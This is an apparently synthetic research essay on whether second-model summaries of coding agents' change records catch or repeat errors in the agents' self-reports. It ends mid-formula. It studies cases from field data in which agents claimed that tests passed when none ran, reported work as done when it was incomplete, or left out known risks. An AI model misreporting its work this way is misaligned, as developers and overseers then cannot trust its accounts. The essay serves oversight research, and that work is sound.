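# Do language-model summaries of change records repeat the errors of agent self-reports?

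## Agent reports, change records and summaries of those records

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools. It opens and edits files and runs commands, reading the output before each next step. Programmers now give agents whole tasks, such as repairing a database or adding a feature, and often return only when the work is done, so they need an account of what happened. They can read the agent's own report, the change record kept by the surrounding software, or a summary of that record by a second language model. The summary is appealing because the model that wrote it did none of the work, but that may not make it more accurate where the agent's report was wrong.

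### Who writes what, and from what

The self-report is the agent's own account of its work, usually a closing message or the description on a pull request (a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main code). The agent writes it from its working conversation, which contains the user's instructions, the agent's earlier plans and commentary, and the tool output. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report has become the main account that developers read before accepting work and that later agents rely on when resuming it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the 435 reports they sampled.

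The system produces the change record. Git, the usual version-control program, generates the diff, a line-by-line listing of what the agent added to and removed from files. The scaffold, the software that executes the agent's tool calls, logs each call and its output. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish narration from the log on the grounds that the agent composes its plan and report but not the log. The agent still has a large influence on the log, since it chooses every action and writes every edited line. It could even print "tests passed" with an `echo` command, but the log would then contain an `echo` command and no test run.

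Both of these studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026, *SWE-chat*) gathered it from developers who had installed a logging tool made by the company Entire. The tool stores each session's transcript on a separate branch of the repository and links it to the code the developer committed. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls. The developers are volunteers and early adopters, so rates from SWE-chat may not carry over to other users. That matters less here because this section uses SWE-chat for single cases.

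Few people will read such logs in full. In the earlier SWE-chat release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the median session had 59 actions and the median self-report made four claims. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the raw trace of a long task at more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

A record summary is a plain-language account of a change record. Its writer, the summarizer, is either a different model from the one that made the change or a separate run of the same model. Products already offer such summaries, but their summarizers do not all get the same input. GitHub, the code-hosting service, documents a feature that puts the raw diffs of a pull request into a prompt and prompts a general-purpose language model to write a paragraph of prose and a bulleted list of key changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot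 Chat improvements for pull requests* (2026), its chat assistant also receives comments, commits and reviews, some of which may come from the author of the change.

Entire's *Inspect Checkpoints in CLI* lists one option that prints a session's raw transcript and another that generates an AI summary. The programming interface that Entire publishes for the summary generator takes a list of modified files and a condensed transcript, which includes the assistant's messages as well as tool calls. The summary can therefore draw on the agent's own account of its work.

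*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its summarizer receives the task description, the extracted action steps, the agent's patch and a reference solution, and is instructed to describe observable actions and edits without inferring correctness. All four products and prototypes produce "a summary by another model", but some of these summaries can be much more independent of the agent than others.

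### What a change record leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to stop a shop's newsletter from going to customers who have unsubscribed. The change record (an invented one) might consist of this diff:

```
--- a/jobs/newsletter.py
+++ b/jobs/newsletter.py
@@ -12,3 +12,4 @@
 def recipients(db):
     people = db.customers()
-    return people
+    active = [p for p in people if not p.unsubscribed]
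+    return active
```

and this log:

```
1  read   jobs/newsletter.py
2  edit   jobs/newsletter.py   (2 lines added, 1 removed)
3  run    pytest tests/test_newsletter.py
          4 passed in 0.31s
```

The agent removed the line with the minus sign and added the two with plus signs. Every entry is accurate, but none of them shows whether unsubscribed customers will stop getting mail, which is what the user wanted to know. The nightly job might build its own list and never call `recipients`. The "unsubscribe" link might set some other field. The four tests may not include an unsubscribed customer. The log also has no step that puts the new code on the server that sends the mail.

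The user may be hoping to read that "unsubscribed customers no longer receive the newsletter", but a summarizer that writes this goes beyond the change record. It would stay within the record by writing "the function now leaves out customers marked as unsubscribed".

Passing tests do not show that a change preserved the documented behaviour. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SilentSwap, a set of test cases for this problem. Each case is a code repository with five altered behaviours. For every alteration, the existing test suite still passes, but a new test of the documented behaviour goes from pass to fail. In the paper's example, an evaluation program stops requiring an exact match and starts accepting answers of similar meaning, so its score no longer measures what its documentation describes. The researchers planted these changes, so SilentSwap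 does not estimate how often agents make them. It does show that a summary such as "changed the scoring code, all existing tests pass" can report the log correctly and still describe the work poorly.

*AgentSight* (2025) presents a tool for monitoring agents at the operating-system level. It uses the term "semantic gap" for a related problem, the gap between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level system actions. In the newsletter example, the gap is instead between the recorded actions and their consequences.

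A change record can also have the wrong level of detail. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a single VLOOKUP formula that causes 500 changes. VLOOKUP finds an entry in one table and returns a matching value. A cell-by-cell record has 500 entries, but the user only needs to check whether the formula looks up the right value in the right place. The paper calls this a mismatch between the "unit of change" and the "unit of understanding". In its preliminary study with eight participants, an early version of the tool highlighted the cells that each step changed. Four participants objected that the logic behind the values stayed hidden, and clicking through a large range to find it was impractical. The paper therefore proposes a "semantic diff", which shows the user the formula, its inputs and its scope.

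They then compared a fuller tool, which included this display, with a plain agent that changed the sheet and summarized its own work. The 16 participants explained what the agent had done in more detail when they used the fuller tool, though they completed about the same share of the task (53 per cent against 50). The tool also paused at every step and let users make local corrections, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the formula display alone. The study is good evidence that people want to see the operation rather than the list of cells. But no outside model wrote the tool's explanations, so the study does not test whether a second writer describes the operation correctly. Such an error would matter more than one in a raw list, because a summarizer that misreads the one formula misdescribes all 500 cells.

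### Two sessions from SWE-chat

In each of the following sessions, the agent's report included a claim that its work did not support. Neither research team produced summaries of the change records, so the statements below about what a summarizer would have written are inferences from the published details.

The first comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The agent's closing message claimed "All tests pass." The session log held twelve actions, some of them file reads and the others commands. Every command was a `grep`, a text search, over the test files, so the agent had never run the tests. A person who compared the claim with the log judged the claim unsupported.

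A careful summary of the record should expose this. It might read, "The agent read files and searched the test files for text. It did not run the tests." To write that, the summarizer only has to read twelve entries correctly, without understanding the software. The same paper has similar examples, including an agent that reported pushing its changes to the remote repository when the log contained no `git push`.

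The tests may well pass, but nobody in the session found out, so the claim is not faithful. A statement about the work is faithful when the record supports it, at the scope and under the conditions stated. Yang and colleagues applied a similar standard when they labelled claims. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something identifiable that the records did not establish. They did not call a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing. An agent that edits code, runs no tests and makes no claim about tests has been faithful, though not very thorough.

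The second session, which Yang and colleagues use as their opening example, is harder. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and wrote: "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user objected did the agent re-examine the routine and find the fault. The routine worked through the SQL (the instructions that create the tables) in chunks, and it discarded every chunk, because each one began with a comment. An invented routine with the same fault might look like this:

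```
for chunk in schema_sql.split(";"):
    if chunk.strip().startswith("--"):   # a comment: skip it
        continue
    db.execute(chunk)
```

The check makes sense for a chunk that contains only a comment. But if every real instruction has a comment line above it, the loop skips all the instructions and finishes without an error.

Here the agent did what it reported doing, and the calls appear in the diff. A summarizer given that diff could easily write "creates the missing tables before the indexers start", making the same error as the agent without having seen its report. It could not have found the fault if the routine was outside the diff. Even with the routine included, it would have had to trace what the loop does to this particular SQL file, which is closer to debugging than to summarizing. The agent also often writes the names and comments in a diff, and these tend to describe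 what the code is for, whether or not it works.

A faithful summary could still have read, "Adds calls to the table-setup routine before the indexers start. Whether the tables then exist remains to be checked." The user would then have known where to look for the bug, although the summary would not have identified it.

### Errors in the agent's favour, and errors of omission

A lenient error is one that favours the agent, whatever its cause. "All tests pass" and the claim about the tables were both lenient errors. A summary that repeated the claim about the tables would also contain a lenient error, even though its writer had no stake in the work. Errors can also run against the agent, as when a summarizer fails to recognise a test command and writes that the agent ran no tests.

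Which errors a second writer can fix depends partly on their cause. A motivated error is a false statement or omission whose direction is explained by what the writer was trained or instructed to achieve; the term does not imply conscious intent. An unmotivated error is a mistake in reading or compressing the record that the writer's aims do not explain. Neither session shows which kind of error it contains. Either training that rewards claims of success or a misreading of search results could produce "All tests pass". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not go as far as calling such claims fabrications.

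Omission, leaving out something the record shows, is harder to pin down, because every summary omits nearly everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure it in self-reports as a share of the log:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

The measure matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions cannot score below 0.93, however well the agent chose the four. It shows how little of the work a report covers, but does not distinguish harmless omissions from damaging ones. For the first session, a summary could read "the agent examined the project and its test files". That is entirely true, but it would give a reader who had also seen "All tests pass" no reason to doubt that claim.

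Yang and colleagues point out a related problem with scoring reports. If the scoring penalizes only false claims, leaving things out becomes the safe choice. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have updated seven places in an interface, but one of them had received only supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error but also hidden the real progress.

Some omissions result from technical limits rather than anyone's aims. According to GitHub's documentation, its pull-request summaries exclude any file with more than 400 added and deleted lines. In large pull requests, GitHub has also seen the feature cover the first 30 files and leave out the rest. If an agent's worst mistake is in a file with 500 changed lines, the summary will omit it because of the size of the change, which still benefits the agent. GitHub also warns that the model may generate inaccurate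 statements.

A summarizer that has never seen the agent's self-report can correct the agent's errors, make the same errors independently, or introduce new ones. The question is which errors fall into each group.

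## What would make a summary independent of the agent

A summary can be independent of the agent in four ways: its writer can read different evidence, start from a fresh context, have different aims, or run on a different model. The phrase "a second model" implies only the last of these, and sometimes not even that, since two models with different names may share a base model.

### Four kinds of independence

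In each of the following invented cases, the summarizer lacks just one kind of independence.

Suppose the agent in the newsletter example committed its change with the message "Stop mailing unsubscribed customers". Another company's model receives the diff and this message in a new conversation, with instructions to be accurate, and writes that unsubscribed customers no longer get mail. Nothing in the diff shows this. The model took the claim from the agent's commit message and had no independent evidence for it.

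A developer can easily withhold the agent's closing message and commit messages from the summarizer. Comments and names are harder to withhold because they are part of the code. The agent might name a test `test_unsubscribed_get_no_mail` when the test only checks that a function returns a list. Software could replace such names with neutral ones, but the code would then be harder to follow, and the summarizer would probably misread more of it. The agent also decides which commands to run. If it runs four tests that pass and skips a fifth that would fail, the log will contain only the four passes, and the change will look better than it is even to a summarizer that reads none of the agent's prose.

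Context is how the conversation presents the work to the summarizing model. A chat model receives each turn with a label that marks it as the user's or the model's own. Suppose a coding tool lets a user switch to another company's model halfway through a session. The tool deletes the first model's prose but passes on its edits and the command output, still labelled as the assistant's. The new model made none of those edits, but because they are labelled as its own, it may judge them more kindly than it would in a fresh context. This example is contrived, because context is seldom the only thing that makes a summary less independent. A model that summarizes its own session at the end usually sees its earlier prose too, and it has the same base model and training as the agent.

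An agent and a summarizer can share an aim even when neither has read the other's output. Suppose a company trains both on ratings from developers who like to hear that the work is finished. The summarizer has a different base model and reads only the bare change record, but its training still favours "unsubscribed customers no longer receive the newsletter" over a duller, more accurate sentence. A prompt can have the same effect. "Explain what this change does for our customers" asks for benefits, and a list of benefits would leave out the missing deployment step. Opposite aims would not guarantee accuracy either. If the company rewarded its summarizer for every fault it reported, training would favour reports of faults that do not exist.

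Finally, the agent and the summarizer may have learned the same misconception. Suppose the agent writes the Python expression `name.rstrip(".txt")` to remove the ending of a file name. The call actually removes every trailing dot, "t" and "x", so `summary.txt` correctly becomes `summary`, but `report.txt` becomes `repor`. Human programmers make this mistake too, and a base model can learn it from their code. A summarizer built on the same base model may write "removes the .txt ending", even in a fresh context and after training for accuracy. A different base model helps only if it did not learn the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that programs by different models failed on the same tests less often than programs by one model, but still far more often than chance.

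Real summarizers can lack several kinds of independence at once. Entire's summary generator receives the agent's messages, so it lacks independent evidence whichever model it uses. A summarizer with all four kinds of independence could still repeat the agent's mistake, since some faults, such as the one behind the missing database tables, are hard for any reader to see.

### Motivated and unmotivated errors

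The remedy for an error depends on its cause. If a summarizer misreads long logs, shortening them or using a model that reads them more accurately should help, but a shorter log may not fix an error that comes from training that favours good news.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates honest mistakes with football linesmen, who do their best to report whether a player is offside but sometimes get it wrong and so mislead even a capable referee. These errors are unmotivated. They would be motivated if a linesman made them only when they helped the club that paid him, even if he sincerely believed every call.

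*Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2019) separated self-serving errors from ordinary ones in experiments with people. Subjects chose between money for themselves and money for a charity. Some saw the charity's amount as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents, and others saw the same sum with "+ 0" at the end. Subjects chose the charity less often when the sum included the zero, as if they could not add it. But when both options gave money to charity, so that nobody could gain from a mistake, the zero made no difference. Subjects who were only asked to work out the sums got 98 per cent of them right, with or without the zero.

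The errors would have looked like poor arithmetic without the version that removed the selfish motive. Exley and Kessler also found that the usual cures for poor arithmetic, such as a simpler task, closer attention or more practice, did not eliminate the motivated errors. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister regenerated all the results of the revised 2024 studies from the original data and code, though they criticised how poorly the code was annotated. This confirms the calculations but is not a new experiment. The subjects were people with money at stake, so the studies are not evidence that language models make motivated errors. The method can still be used to test language models, by keeping the facts the same, changing what the writer stands to gain, and checking whether the errors change.

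### Why the direction of errors does not reveal their cause

A summarizer with no stake in the work can still make errors that nearly all favour the agent, so this pattern does not by itself show that the summarizer's training or instructions are to blame.

To tell whether a summarizer is biased toward leniency, a researcher has to compare its error rate on faulty edits with its error rate on sound ones, because the raw count of lenient errors mostly reflects how many faulty edits were in the test. For example, if a test contains 90 faulty edits and 10 sound ones, and the summarizer misjudges 10% of each kind, it will label nine faulty edits as sound and one sound edit as faulty. Nine of its ten errors are then lenient, even though its error rate is the same for both kinds of edit.

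Even a real difference between those two rates need not come from a motive. For instance, a summarizer that relies too heavily on the names and comments in the code will err towards reporting success. Missing work is also easier to overlook than work that went wrong. A failed test leaves a line in the log, but a deployment that never happened leaves none, so a summarizer that reads the log entry by entry will miss it.

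Motivated errors can also run against the agent, as with the summarizer whose maker rewards it for finding faults. So a researcher has to change something and watch what happens to the errors:

| Change | If the error is motivated | If the error is unmotivated |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or reverse the reward or instruction that favours good news | The error becomes rarer or changes direction | The error rate stays about the same |
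| Ask a neutral question about the same log entry | The model often answers correctly | The model usually makes the same mistake |
| Make the record shorter or clearer | The error rate changes little | The error becomes rarer |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty in language models by pressuring a model to make a false statement, then comparing that statement with the model's answer to a neutral question about the same fact. Further checks test whether the neutral answer is consistent. A gap between the pressured statement and the neutral answer counts as dishonesty, and a gap between the neutral answer and the truth counts as inaccuracy. For a summarizer, the pressured statement might be "all tests pass" in a summary for a customer, and the neutral question might be "Which commands in this log ran tests?" If no tests ran and the model answers "none", it was able to read the log correctly,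 so the false summary would count as dishonesty rather than inaccuracy.

If a summarizer gives the wrong answer under both the original prompt and a neutral one, the cause is less clear. The neutral prompt removes the request for good news, but training on ratings that rewarded good news may still shape the answer. That bias would then look like incompetence. To rule this out, a researcher would need two versions of the model that differ only in the suspect training, and outsiders rarely have them. Removing the request can also mislead because it changes what the model attends to. A better test is to ask for bad news instead. If the summarizer overlooks failures when asked for good news and invents them when asked for bad news, inattention is not a good explanation.

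The two causes can also combine. A summarizer with a motive may make errors mainly on ambiguous records, because they are easier to misread in a convenient way. In that case a clearer record would reduce even motivated errors, and the last row of the table would be misleading. Exley and Kessler's zero is a counterexample because no reader could find it ambiguous, but that evidence comes from people rather than language models.

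### How often both accounts are wrong

A user who reads a summary after the agent's report wants to know how often both will be wrong about the same thing. Let *a* be the share of claims on which the agent is wrong, *s* the share on which the summary is wrong, and *r* the correlation between their errors. Then:

P(both wrong) = as + r·sqrt(a(1−a)s(1−s))

The first term is the probability that both accounts would be wrong if their errors were uncorrelated. The second follows from the definition of correlation. If each account scores 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right, the covariance of the two scores is P(both wrong) − *as*, and *r* is that covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, sqrt(a(1−a)) and sqrt(s(1−s)). Solving for P(both wrong) gives the formula.

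Suppose the agent is wrong on 20 per cent of claims and the summary on 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The product *as* is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. If the errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), both accounts are wrong on 2 per cent of claims. If *r* = 0.5, they are both wrong on 0.02 + 0.06 = 8 per cent. For 1,000 claims:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
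| Only the agent wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Only the summary wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Both right | 720 | 780 |

The agent makes 200 errors and the summary makes 100 in both columns. If their errors are uncorrelated, the summary misses 20 of the agent's errors, or 10 per cent. With *r* = 0.5 it misses 80, or 40 per cent. A company that measured only its summarizer's accuracy would not see this difference. To see it, the company has to score the agent's report and the summary on the same claims.

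A correlation of 0.5 is also higher than it seems, because *r* cannot exceed about 0.67 at these error rates. The summary contains only 100 errors, so the two accounts can both be wrong on at most 100 claims.

The agent's report and the summary can both be wrong and still disagree. If the agent reports seven updated files, the summary lists five, and the true number is six, the formula counts a joint error, but the user can see the disagreement and check. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent ran the tests, two wrong answers must match. The 80 joint errors are therefore an upper limit on how many of the agent's errors the summary would appear to confirm.

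### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in multiversion programming, also called N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. The case for the method's high reliability depends on that independence.

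Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any reference books.

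Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set for each one, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the output with that of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed.

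The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on only about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes that a competent programmer could easily make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave wrong results in borderline cases because the program worked with limited precision. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for one of the two. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities,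 so contact between classmates is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson also asked the students which parts of the problem were most difficult, and found the answers "surprisingly similar".

The students had separate contexts, since none of them read another's program, but they shared a specification and, presumably, much of their mathematical education. That resembles an agent and a summarizer with different developers and overlapping training data. The resemblance is only partial, because writing a program from a specification is a different task from describing a record of changes. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used.

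*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by coding agents. It again found far more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently, though majority voting still reduced the average number of failures.

### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multiversion programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

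Avizienis argued that the students had followed a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, far less often than the programs with published failure rates in the critics' own experiments. They added that nobody had run a controlled comparison to see whether a more rigorous process reduces joint failures. Such a process might well have made the failures less correlated, but the critics had no data to show it.

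The critics also claimed to have found the opposite result. In an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, six versions had contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment had come from faults that looked unrelated. They also found no sign that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence, but a NASA team that included Kelly had tested 20 other programs and rejected independence. This is the strongest part of the reply, because Kelly was one of the critics.

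Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if those versions' outputs differed, while Joseph held that only matching wrong outputs lead to a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable majority has also failed, because its purpose is to keep running. That is right for a missile launcher, but Joseph's objection is stronger for summaries, because a user with two conflicting accounts can stop and open the record.

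### Uneven difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separate authors can fail together even if they share no misconceptions, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

They imagined a large population of programmers and gave each input a number θ, the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random. On any one input, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². But the joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of θ², and:

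average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independent programs would. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

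The effect can be much larger. Suppose two readers of a change record each misread nine claims in ten with probability 0.05 and the tenth with probability 0.65. (These numbers are again illustrative.) Each reader's overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.11. If difficulty were even, both would be wrong with probability 0.11² = 0.0121. The actual figure is:

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.65² = 0.0445

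The second reader therefore repeats about 40 per cent of the first reader's errors instead of 11 per cent, although neither has influenced the other. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.33 in the earlier formula. About 95 per cent of the errors they share are in the hard tenth of the claims.

The example also shows that *r* depends on the mix of easy and hard claims. The correlation is zero within each group and appears only when the two are combined. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together. A value of *r* measured on simple changes may therefore be a poor guide to its value on complicated ones.

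Improving both readers can make their errors overlap more. If they stop misreading the easy claims, their error rate drops from 11 to 6.5 per cent, but the second reader now repeats 65 per cent of the first one's errors, because all the remaining errors are on hard claims. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in multiversion programming, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

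Extra summarizers don't help much with the hard claims either. If three summarizers vote on each yes-or-no claim, the overall error rate falls from 11 to about 8 per cent. But on the hard tenth of claims, the majority is wrong 72 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single summarizer. As more summarizers are added, the overall rate climbs back towards 10 per cent because the majority tends towards the wrong answer on every hard claim.

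All this assumes that the same claims are hard for both readers. If instead a different tenth of the claims is hard for each reader, both are wrong with probability 0.0085, which is lower than independence predicts. A second model is therefore most useful if it has trouble with different claims from the agent, and a different name or maker does not ensure that. Better evidence may help more than a different model. In the case of the missing database tables, a summarizer that received the set-up routine and the output of a test run might easily tell that the fix had failed.

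Knight and Leveson's programs had to return an answer for every input, but a summarizer can write that the record does not show whether a claim is true. For the hardest claims, that may be the only accurate thing to write.

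## Field studies of how agents report their own work

In the formula for joint errors, *a* is the share of claims the agent gets wrong. Several teams have estimated something like it from real development work, by comparing what agents wrote with session logs, diffs or developers' complaints. Only one of these studies had a second model describe the same changes, and it did not report how often those descriptions were wrong. The studies therefore give estimates of agents' errors, but not of how often record summaries repeat them.

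The studies also overlap in their data. Three draw on SWE-chat and three on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, so a quirk of either collection could affect several papers. SWE-chat covers only public repositories, and about 69 per cent of its data comes from one agent, Claude Code, according to Baumann and colleagues.

### How often reports contain an unfaithful claim

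Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One author checked the claims in each report against the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent). Of those, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

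A claim did not count as unfaithful if the records neither confirmed nor refuted it, so the true share may be higher. Reports from long sessions also had a smaller chance of being sampled. Yang and colleagues therefore present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

The error rate per claim is lower. The team tested an automatic detector on 2,356 of the labelled claims. It flagged 86.98 per cent of the unfaithful claims and did not flag 97.76 per cent of the faithful ones. Of the claims it flagged, 90.93 per cent were unfaithful. Together, these figures imply that about 20 per cent of the claims were unfaithful. This is the closest available field estimate of *a* and happens to match the value in the earlier worked example. The studies give no estimate of *r*, the correlation with a summarizer's errors.

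For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had published with a tool called SpecStory. They used GPT-5.4 to extract episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of the episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93 per cent.

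GPT-5.4 labelled 22.58 per cent of the episodes as inaccurate self-reporting. In one of these, a developer asked an agent to verify that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried to add an extra IP address, they got a database error because the column for it did not exist.

The 22.58 per cent is a share of complaints, not of reports, so it cannot be compared with the 37.24 per cent. It also omits every false claim that the developer missed or worked around without complaining.

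Tang and colleagues found that the share of complaints about inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026. Misalignment of all kinds became rarer per user turn over the same period, so inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent. The rise was not statistically significant within code-editor or command-line sessions taken separately. The share could have risen partly because command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports make up more of the complaints, were concentrated later in the period.

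### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues classified errors by kind, starting from 1,221 of the annotations that Tang and colleagues had filed under inaccurate self-reporting. To limit the study to clear errors, they kept only cases in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. Two authors compared each claim with the records. They sorted 339 claims into eleven subtypes under four categories, with a few claims in more than one category, and left another 56 unsorted because the records were inconclusive.

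Overstated task success is the largest category, with 69.3 per cent of the claims. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request had not changed. In 110 of the claims in this category, the agent said that work was complete when a part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle, and in another 56 it inferred a working result from an intermediate step, as with the missing database tables.

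Misreported observations make up 13.3 per cent. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10.

Faulty technical explanations account for 12.4 per cent. An agent investigating why an app played no sound reported that a particular audio function produces a silent stream. It had not isolated that function from the rest of the audio code, so the cause could have been elsewhere.

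The remaining category, misattributed evidence, covers 8.3 per cent. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and wrote that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it referred to an older commit, because the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

Some of these errors would be easier for a summarizer to avoid than others. It only has to count entries in a listing to get the number of to-do files right. It has to check whether the commit in the health check matches the one the agent had just pushed to avoid the production error. It could avoid the audio error by describing the edit without giving a cause for the silence. The "Done" error is harder to avoid because the summarizer would need the name of the branch the pull request tracked, which the agent looked up only after the user complained.

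The true share of overstated success among reporting errors is probably lower than 69.3 per cent. Users notice when a feature that the agent called finished does not work, but few will check the number of files in a list. They also have little reason to challenge an agent that understates what it did. The figure covers only errors that users caught and agents conceded, so the mix of errors in the 435 sampled reports may be different.

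### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to, in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. A language model split each report into claims. Software then matched a claim to a log entry if the claim named a file or command, and a model decided most of the other cases. Mean omission was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about one in eleven logged actions. The model overestimated how often the log supported the agent's claims, so the true omission may be slightly higher.

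The omission rate mostly reflects brevity, since a typical report makes only four claims about 59 actions. The rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code.

The researchers' other measure, recoverability, asks how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave a model the report alone and had it list the actions that the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and executing. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the log, using the F1 score:

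F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions listed + actions logged)

The mean F1 was 0.202, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. This score also depends heavily on length. Suppose a log contains 59 reads, edits and commands, and the model infers only four of them from the report, all correctly. F1 is then 8 ÷ 63, or about 0.13. The researchers had also told the model not to list actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. The low mean therefore shows that the reports are short, but it does not show that they mislead.

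A controlled experiment gives better evidence on whether the omitted facts matter. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on 37 programming tasks from a standard benchmark and used the records to generate 4,799 questions about matters such as failed attempts and remaining risks. A model scored 52.0 per cent when it read only the agent's reports and 92.7 per cent when it had the full record. The gap was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two models had both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

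In one session, the agent noticed that its change could cause a server error for certain users after a password change, but its progress reports did not convey this. Such an omission is lenient because the missing fact counts against the work.

When Xu and colleagues put the questions to the agents directly, the agents scored 93.6 per cent, so they had left out a good deal that they could have reported. Lack of space explains some of the omissions, since rewriting the reports at the same total length, with the full record in view, raised the score by only about eight points. That rewriting is the closest thing here to a test of record summaries, but it is a loose one because the full record included the agent's own commentary and reasoning. With only what a user could scroll back through in the terminal, the reading model scored 73.6 per cent. The questions were also drawn from the record,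 which gives an advantage to anyone who has read it.

### Drift toward the plan

Agents often announce what they are going to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report resembles this plan more than it resembles the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of the same six action types. They then found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of each pair, meaning the longest series of entries that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. From these they calculated:

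divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

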